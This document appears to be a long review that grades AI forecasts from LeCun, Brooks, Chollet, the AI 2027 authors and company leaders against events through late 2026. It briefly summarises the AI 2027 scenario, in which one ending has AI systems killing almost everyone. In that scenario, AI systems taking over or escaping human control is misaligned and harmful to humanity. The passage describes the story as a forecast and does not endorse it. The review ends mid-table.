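LeCun's dated forecasts are about when people will stop using language models. According to bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he predicted in May 2023 that systems like ChatGPT would fade into obscurity within five years, or by May 2028. In January 2025 he gave the approach three to five years, and said that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use a language model as the central component of an AI system. This moved his outer deadline 20 months later, to January 2030.

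None of these deadlines has come, but LeCun made another prediction that falls due sooner. He said in the French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* that the industry would recognise the change of approach by early 2027. As of December 2026, there is little sign of this among the leading companies, whose strongest systems are still built around language models.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how different actions would change the world and can therefore plan by comparing the outcomes. It would learn mostly from video and other sensors, and would predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every detail. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build one. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called the idea that language models would reach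 human-level intelligence "complete BS". He thought that in five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to that level.

LeCun's case is strongest for the physical world. No robot can do the household chores that a ten-year-old can. But he went too far in summer 2026 when, according to the French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called language models "completely useless" with real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

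### Brooks and the missing engine

Brooks made a more sweeping claim than LeCun about what language models lacked, but he was more cautious about timing and gave no date. He wrote in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that language models might "find a niche" but were not the foundation for general intelligence, and that their novelty would wear off. The market for them has since become very large, with Todd reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

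After GPT-4 came out that March, Brooks wrote in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that such models could not reason and had no model of the world. He made nine predictions for the period up to 2030. One, that it would become easier to build software resembling existing software, has clearly come true. Another, that people would build surprising things, both good and bad, was almost certain to come true.

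Brooks also predicted that any reliable application would have to be tightly "boxed in", which would severely limit its creativity. He was right that reliability often comes from checks around the model, but those checks need not limit creativity. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean checks a model's proofs while leaving it free to try any idea, and systems that use Lean have produced original proofs.

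Brooks also predicted that no viable robotics application would make serious use of language models by 2030. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't refute his forecast, but the forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2023.

Brooks's older forecasts did better. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" would follow deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He counts language models as that next big thing, and the paper that introduced their basic design had appeared in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. It is also questionable whether they came after deep learning, since they are deep neural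 networks.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet turned his criticism into a test, so it is the easiest to check. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written at Google, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a system has had unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from what it already knows. A chess program that has played millions of games is highly skilled, but may be unable to learn a new game from three examples.

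His puzzles therefore use unfamiliar rules and give very few examples. The solver sees about three pairs of small coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change. The first grid in a pair might show a closed green outline, and the second the same outline with its inside filled in yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help.

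GPT-3 solved none of the tasks in François Chollet's ARC benchmark in 2020, and in mid-2024 the much larger GPT-4o solved about 5%. In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He expected a solution to the benchmark to combine neural networks with a search through programs that each describe a possible rule.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on François Chollet's ARC-AGI test, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier language models could not. He has since released two harder versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles that combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

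| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | More than four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 months |

Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) give the early scores for the two newer versions, and Zvi Mowshowitz's reports of November 2026 give the latest ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

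Chollet was right that making models bigger was not enough. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released two months after it announced o3, lacked o3's training in reasoning and solved only about 10% of the original puzzles. But the companies he thought were heading the wrong way introduced that kind of training within months of his "off-ramp" remark. In 2025 he told Patel that he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen.

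The latest scores are harder to interpret because developers know the format and can practise on similar puzzles, which makes each version less novel over time. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. He stated this standard before the newer scores came in, so it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the target each time he writes a harder test. But under this standard, a perfect score on any one version can't show that AGI has arrived.

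### Errors, reliability and the economy

The critics were right that fluent answers could be false. Brooks asked ChatGPT how to make a piece of software run on a new Apple chip, and it gave him detailed instructions using functions that did not exist. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that language models invented. Better training and links to real sources have reduced such errors but not ended them. The critics argued that people can't tell in advance where models will make mistakes, not that models would make them everywhere.

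ARC-AGI-3 gives a recent example of this unevenness. The same model scored 30 points lower on the same games when the test setup changed. A person who can play a game perfectly doesn't usually become almost a third worse at it when it is presented differently. This matters for work that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. The argument from accumulating errors still has some force there, because noticing a mistake afterwards doesn't help.

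The economic effects have also been slower than enthusiasts hoped. Todd finds no large effects so far on economic output or employment. But at the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, while most forecasters on the expert panel had expected 4%. These findings fit Brooks's view that research and economic change move at different speeds, but give little support to his idea that the novelty would wear off.

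### Whether the critics foresaw the additions

Marcus and others now reply that today's systems are not the ones they criticised. Developers have added search, tools and reinforcement learning. According to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus has said that some of the results "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbolic AI. The reply deserves credit only if the critics described these additions before they worked.

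Marcus did describe some of them. His 2022 essay called for hybrids and counted AlphaGo as one because it combines a neural network with search. By that standard, which he set in advance, a language model that runs a calculator, writes and executes code, or checks its proofs in Lean is also a hybrid.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the weights of the same neural network and adds no symbolic part. The models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary English, and OpenAI's did so without tools. This result counts against Marcus's claim that symbols were much better placed than neural networks to reason through complex situations. Replying that words are symbols too would be a weak defense, because GPT-3 also wrote in words and he used it as his example of what was wrong.

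In January 2023 Brooks remarked that one might classify even ChatGPT as neurosymbolic, since it contained more machinery than a plain neural network. If the term covers the ChatGPT of 2022, it doesn't distinguish today's systems from the ones Marcus criticised. Every useful AI system runs alongside ordinary software, so the claim that the winning system will contain some symbolic part is almost impossible to refute.

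Brooks wrote in March 2023 that models, however large they grew, would produce original work only with "some other sort of engine attached". His forecast was about half right, because search and proof checkers fit that description well, but a model that has learned to reason through further training has no other engine attached. Of the four, Chollet has the best claim to having been right. He named search while a system works on a problem as the missing ingredient, and the first model to do well on his test, OpenAI's o3, used a great deal of computation at that stage. OpenAI has not published enough detail about o3 to show whether it searched in the way he had in mind.

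This reply is harder for LeCun to use. According to the 2023 notes on his talk, a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve the problem, though it isn't clear whether this was his view or the note-taker's. By January 2025 he was dismissing such additions as attempts to "bolt some warts" onto the models, and said reasoning and planning would have to come from something different. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him calling chain of thought a "very, very inefficient" way to approach reasoning. It may well be inefficient, but his earlier claim was that language models could not reason at all.

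Even if LeCun is right that AGI needs a new approach, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted $n$ years has a chance of $n/(n+m)$ of lasting another $m$. The basic design of today's language models is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance that an equally important advance will arrive within three years:

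$$\frac{9}{9+3} = 75\%\ \text{chance that it has not}.$$

The rule is crude, and a very similar one gave 2050 as the date of the first Millennium Prize solution by AI. In January 2025 LeCun himself forecast faster progress, hoping to have a completely different kind of system working within three to five years. He and the companies he criticises disagree much more about how to build human-level AI than about when it will arrive, though the word "doomed" might suggest otherwise.

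## Company leaders and detailed scenarios, 2021 to 2026

While the critics listed what language models would never do, a few people close to the AI companies wrote detailed accounts of how the models would keep improving. The heads of those companies also predicted when machines would be able to do most intellectual work. Enough of these forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026 to judge their accuracy so far.

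### Kokotajlo's story of 2021

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI. He later worked at OpenAI, left, and set up the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project* traces the group's origins to this story.

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened |
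|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations | About right, by outside estimates |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Three years early: Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
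| 2026 | Language models trained further by reinforcement learning become assistants that do serious paid work | About right |
| By 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | Nothing on that scale |

The story gave no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score, and a list like this one depends on which sentences the grader picks. Still, Kokotajlo described the order of events well. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed a year later expected to wait years for things that ChatGPT did within months. His worst error was about how people and governments would use the technology, which he couldn't extrapolate from a trend.

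### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and meant by it models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He assumed that computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half a power of ten a year, so that effective compute would grow by a factor of

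$$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10$$

every year. This was an excellent estimate, since the actual figure in Crox's 2025 review was 10.7.

The next step in the argument was much weaker. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that a similar increase in effective compute would bring another jump of the same size by 2027. But nobody has a unit for measuring such jumps, so it is unclear why the next one should reach the level of a working AI researcher rather than fall short of it or go well past it.

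His forecast runs to the end of 2027. In one shorter-term extrapolation, he predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue rate would reach $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. It reached that level a few months late.

### How five authors built *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, which is probably the most detailed AI forecast anyone has made. They wrote the story a few months at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers. They explained in separate papers their reasoning about computing power, when coding would be automated, and how fast progress would be after that.

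The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 it sells AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but often bungle tasks. It concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and during 2026 its agents take over more and more of the coding. In March 2027 it has a program that codes better than the best human engineers, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. In one ending the AI systems kill almost everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time and a small group of people keeps control.

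The authors thought 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence, but critics often took the title to mean that it would more likely than not arrive by then. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028, and Lifland's for the superhuman coder was 2030. Both forecasts were bold, but neither would be refuted if these milestones were not reached by the end of 2027.

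### Working out a "pace of progress"

The authors published their first grades in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. In its simplest form, the multiplier is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems, the best score was 72% at the start. The authors expected 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%:

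$$\frac{74.5 - 72}{85 - 72} = \frac{2.5}{13} \approx 0.19$$

Pace can also be measured by comparing waiting times. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, in October, so it moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

Other predictions did better. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power also grew mostly on pace. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' April 2025 model, or 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph they published at the time, which contained an error.

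Overall, the authors estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, they averaged within each subject first and got between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They chose the method that made them look worse for a reasonable reason, which was that computing power matters less than what AI can do with it.

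They then stretched the rest of the story to fit. The scenario's decisive year starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace these become

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32\ \text{months} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51\ \text{months},$$

so the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down.

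This calculation assumes that everything after 2026 happens as in the story, only later. But most of what *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 and 2026 extended existing trends, and the claim that made it famous is that AI will then speed up its own development enormously. Someone who expected the trends to continue but no speedup could have scored just as well so far. The authors conceded that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident either way about a takeoff in 2027.

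### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of actual progress to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. Some of the increase came from fast progress in the first half of 2026. But they had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench had been one of their worst misses. Removing it makes sense when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a judgment of the forecast's accuracy should count old misses as much as new hits.

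The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technical ones. It predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority, but its authors found no sign of this. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was. Their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen. They were close on the gap between American and Chinese models, which they had predicted would be about six months and now estimated at four.

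By Todd's account, revenue has already passed the scenario's end-of-2026 target, but the length of coding tasks AI can complete is likely to fall far short. The scenario had the leading company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September and $55 billion by the end of the year. Todd reports that Anthropic's rate was already about $65 billion in September. The model that produced the scenario's dates also implied that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time. Todd wrote in October that six hours by the end of the year looked about right. Going from six hours to 120 takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ doublings, or seventeen months at one doubling every four months. METR's tests become less reliable for such long tasks, but that alone can't explain a twentyfold gap.

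The authors graded their own predictions, but they put every numerical prediction and its result in a public spreadsheet and admitted errors that few readers would have found. Their verdict that most of the non-numerical predictions were on pace is less well supported. One prediction was that models would be updated frequently after release, and a reader objected that the authors had never defined "frequently". Another described what companies train their models to do, and the authors granted that it was already true when they published it.

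### The authors' dates move later and then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025. Around the start of 2026 they were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April they began bringing their dates forward, and in November they switched to forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make even the best human researchers dispensable.

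| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April change came mainly from newer models, which had kept up a fast trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the length of tasks an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that second revision alone brings the date about half a year closer ($4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3$ months),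 so a good part of the shift came from a new guess about what coding automation requires.

By August the authors had more confidence in a different quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo thought that it stood at 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a factor of about 20. The waiting time is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21\ \text{months},$$

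which gives May 2028. The starting value is hard to pin down, however. Anthropic's staff had put their own speedup at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, figures that METR itself considered too low. With 1.2 in place of 2, the same formula gives 33 months and a date in 2029.

Then METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies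 or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The evidence for such a large change is thin. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a multiplicative scale, which reproduces the authors' figure ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$), its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The authors' simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made mistakes. In August, they had also judged AI's contribution to research speed to be among the areas furthest behind the scenario. If their estimate of it moved from well behind to five months ahead in one autumn, the contribution is either changing extremely fast or very hard to measure, and probably both.

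### Criticism from outside

The most detailed early criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. The authors' timelines model gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, all the later ones together take only a limited time:

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,T$$

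If the first doubling takes five months, the model predicts that AI can do tasks of *any* length after 50 months. Starting from tasks of a minute or an hour makes little difference, so the forecast barely depended on how long a task AI could already do, the one thing METR had measured. Titotal also found that past data gave this curve little support. The authors still concluded that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, but they accepted some of the corrections and later conceded that these might move their median significantly.

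Some contributors to the forecast were also doubtful. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the paper on timelines, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors thought. Six months after publication, it quoted Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the obstacle for agents was "actually making it work."

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google used AI. An estimate based on benchmark scores implied that by September 2026 the best models could complete 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which works out to about twelve minutes. When he matched the original *AI 2027* trajectory to the models the two companies were using,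 it was more than a hundred times too high.

Naam's comparison is a serious problem for anyone who reads benchmark task lengths as a description of ordinary work. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real assignments are often vague and sometimes impossible. The impossible ones also weaken the comparison, because no system can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the requests can't be fulfilled. Anthropic, which the November forecast was mainly about, may also be ahead of the other two. Naam replies that Anthropic should then publish its data, and says it made METR black out the most compelling evidence in its report. Until Anthropic publishes the data, outsiders have to take the central fact behind the new dates largely on trust.

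### Amodei, Altman and Musk

Company leaders rarely explain their forecasts in as much detail. The table gives the best-known dated claims by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for programming in general |
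| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Partly true, for coding |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of a "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
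| Musk, May 2024 | "Next year", when asked how long until AGI | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, early 2026 | AGI by the end of the year | End of 2026 | Not so far |

Amodei made the claim about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, and added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. When the first deadline passed, he said that the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. The forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* reports that he narrowed this under questioning to many teams, "not uniformly", and calls his defence an obfuscation. The criticism is fair, because nobody who heard "the code" in March would have thought he meant code at selected companies.

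The figure is also a weaker measure of productivity than it seems. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that in autumn 2025 AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but some staff estimated that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%. A programmer can have AI write every line and still spend most of the day deciding what it should write and checking the result.

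Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" matters more, and the company made it officially, in advice to the US government. Amodei had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he would call the forecast false if by the start of July 2027 AI clearly couldn't run AI research without people, do the remote scientific work of most companies or do most remote office jobs. He put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%.

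Greenblatt also worked out what AI should be able to do along the way if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, it should usually finish engineering tasks that take a person many months, and finish 90% of those that take a few weeks. OpenAI's recorded results are far lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without human help, up from 23% and 13% in March. The part of Amodei's description that has come true most clearly is mathematics, since AI now proves theorems that no one had managed to prove. His description of AI working alone like a capable employee looks unlikely to come true by early 2027, although the success rates for both groups of research tasks at least doubled in seven months.

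Altman's claim about agents is too vague to settle. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. But Altman had said only "may", and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a yearly rate of over $500 million, so some companies were clearly using agents for real work. Agents for everyday errands, such as ordering food, attracted few users that year, as *AI 2027* had predicted.

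OpenAI set the research intern as a target for its own engineers, and Altman warned that the company might totally fail to meet it. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its success by its own definition and measurements, and that much of the evidence is about spending.

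By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for each day that a person worked. These figures don't establish that the effort was useful, as OpenAI partly acknowledged. Its data on results are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents' success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves a model to users. But human interns also need help and are better at some things than others, so OpenAI probably did meet the goal in the ordinary sense of the word "intern". Its deadline for a true automated researcher will be a much harder test, because the qualifier "under human direction" will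 no longer excuse the agents' need for help.

Musk's record is the worst of the three. In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2022 he said only that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against that claim. In 2024 he again predicted 2025. In *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Intelligibberish quotes Musk's answer as "Next year" and complains that he moves the date forward twelve months each January. His latest deadline is less than four weeks away. AI does outperform every human at some tasks, but no company has a system that does so across the full range of intellectual work. As with his promises about driverless cars, Musk was right about the direction of progress, but his dates were of no use for planning.

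### Todd's comparison and its questions

Despite this record, company leaders fared relatively well in Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts with about eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

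That rule could apply to longer forecasts in two ways. Anthropic's "early 2027" was about two years away when the company announced it. If leaders are late by up to a year, powerful AI should arrive by early 2028. If they take up to three times as long as they say, it should arrive by early 2031. Both versions give the same limit for six-month promises, so we can't tell from those which is right. The three-year difference is as large as many of the disagreements about AGI.

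The choice of questions also favours the leaders, because Todd's numerical questions were mostly about mathematics, coding and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. The expert panel had answered those questions with numbers and probabilities, but Amodei, Altman and Musk had not, so the groups were not tested in the same way. Questions about household robots or driverless taxis would have made some leaders look much worse. All the results also come from a single period of rapid progress, when anyone inclined to expect a lot from AI would have done well, whether or not they understood it.

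Todd did include some slower-moving subjects. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. He also acknowledged his own misses, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. But he calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts because of the 70% to 90% grade that its authors gave themselves after dropping some of their early misses.

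AI Forecast Ledger, which records "the loudest public predictions about AI", found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true. Three of the four misses were the claims by Amodei, Altman and Musk about 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and loud predictions are likely to be extreme ones. The ledger's result is still compatible with Todd's, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a failure, while Todd would count it as nearly right. The ledger's standard is more useful to a company deciding whether to hire programmers next spring, while Todd's is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI within five years.

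## Who makes confident claims, and why

Company leaders have an incentive to promise a lot because it helps them raise money. But philosophers, mathematicians and critics with much less to gain have often been just as confident, and many of them underestimated AI.

| Claimants | Kind of claim | Grounds | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Simon and Newell, Good, Minsky (1950–1970) | Timing | A few early programs, and rough arithmetic about brains and storage | Too early, mostly by decades |
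| Dreyfus and Lighthill (1965–1973) | Method; for Dreyfus, close to an impossibility claim | Failures of existing programs, and a view of how people think | Too pessimistic about digital computers; about right on hand-written rules |
| Minsky and Papert (1969 and 1988) | Method | Theorems about simple networks | Too pessimistic about networks with more layers |
| McCarthy, Japan's Fifth Generation planners, Lenat (1958–1986) | Method, with some dates | The generality and exactness of logic | Too optimistic about logic |
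| Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg, Cotra (1988–2020) | Timing | Trends in computing power | Kurzweil mostly too early; Cotra probably too late; Legg still open |
| Hinton, Musk and car executives (2015–2019) | Timing and effects on jobs | Fast progress in image recognition | Too early |
| Surveyed researchers and superforecasters (2016–2026) | Timing, with probabilities | Judgment, and past rates of change | Too late on mathematics and language; too early on some physical tasks |
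| Marcus, LeCun, Brooks, Chollet (2019–2026) | Method | Mistakes that language models made | Too pessimistic about the next few years; still open for AGI |
| Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Altman, Musk (2021–2026) | Timing | Trends, and knowledge from inside the companies | Mostly somewhat too early; Musk by years |

No single bias can explain both the overestimates and the underestimates. But in forecasts about method, people tended to overrate the approach they worked on and underrate its rivals. Minsky and Papert, who favoured symbolic programs, thought that adding layers to neural networks would be sterile. McCarthy and Lenat expected too much from logic. LeCun's case against language models is also a case for the world models he is building, though it is too early to say whether he has overrated them. Dreyfus doesn't fit this pattern, because he had no rival program to promote. Nor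 do the surveyed researchers, who had published on machine learning but still underestimated what it would do in mathematics.

### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

Most attempts to find a common cause have concentrated on dated forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions gathered by researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

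Thirty-four of the 95 forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. This fits Minsky, who was about 40 when he said "within a generation" in 1967, but not Simon, who allowed only ten years for his predictions and was still working long after they had failed. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that people prefer such dates. Fifteen forecasts in the collection had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead.

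Another theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the expected death, about nine would have fallen that close ($55 \times 10/60 \approx 9$). So there is little sign that fear of death influenced the predictions much.

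Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. Experts judge well when a problem comes up repeatedly, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

They also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes lots of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, such as when a company will finish a video game or how fast chips will improve. Nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. They complained that forecasters who predict human-level AI from computing power assume that only grind is left, often without arguing for it. This explains well why Moravec was more accurate about computers than about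 minds. It may also explain why extrapolation has worked better since 2020, because companies have improved language models partly by spending more on the same basic design.

### A misread spreadsheet column

The best-known finding of the 2012 study, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. The finding had seemed to show that knowing about AI was no help in predicting it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions had that entry, exactly the number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. Both agreed that they had made an error.

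"Expert authority" apparently meant either that an expert had given a date without reasons or that someone else had relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument therefore ended up among the non-experts, as Marcus Hutter did, while Brad Darrach, a journalist for *Life*, ended up among the experts. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups because the collection had several predictions from each of them, so it is not surprising that the groups looked alike.

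Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual field, which Grace published with the correction.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
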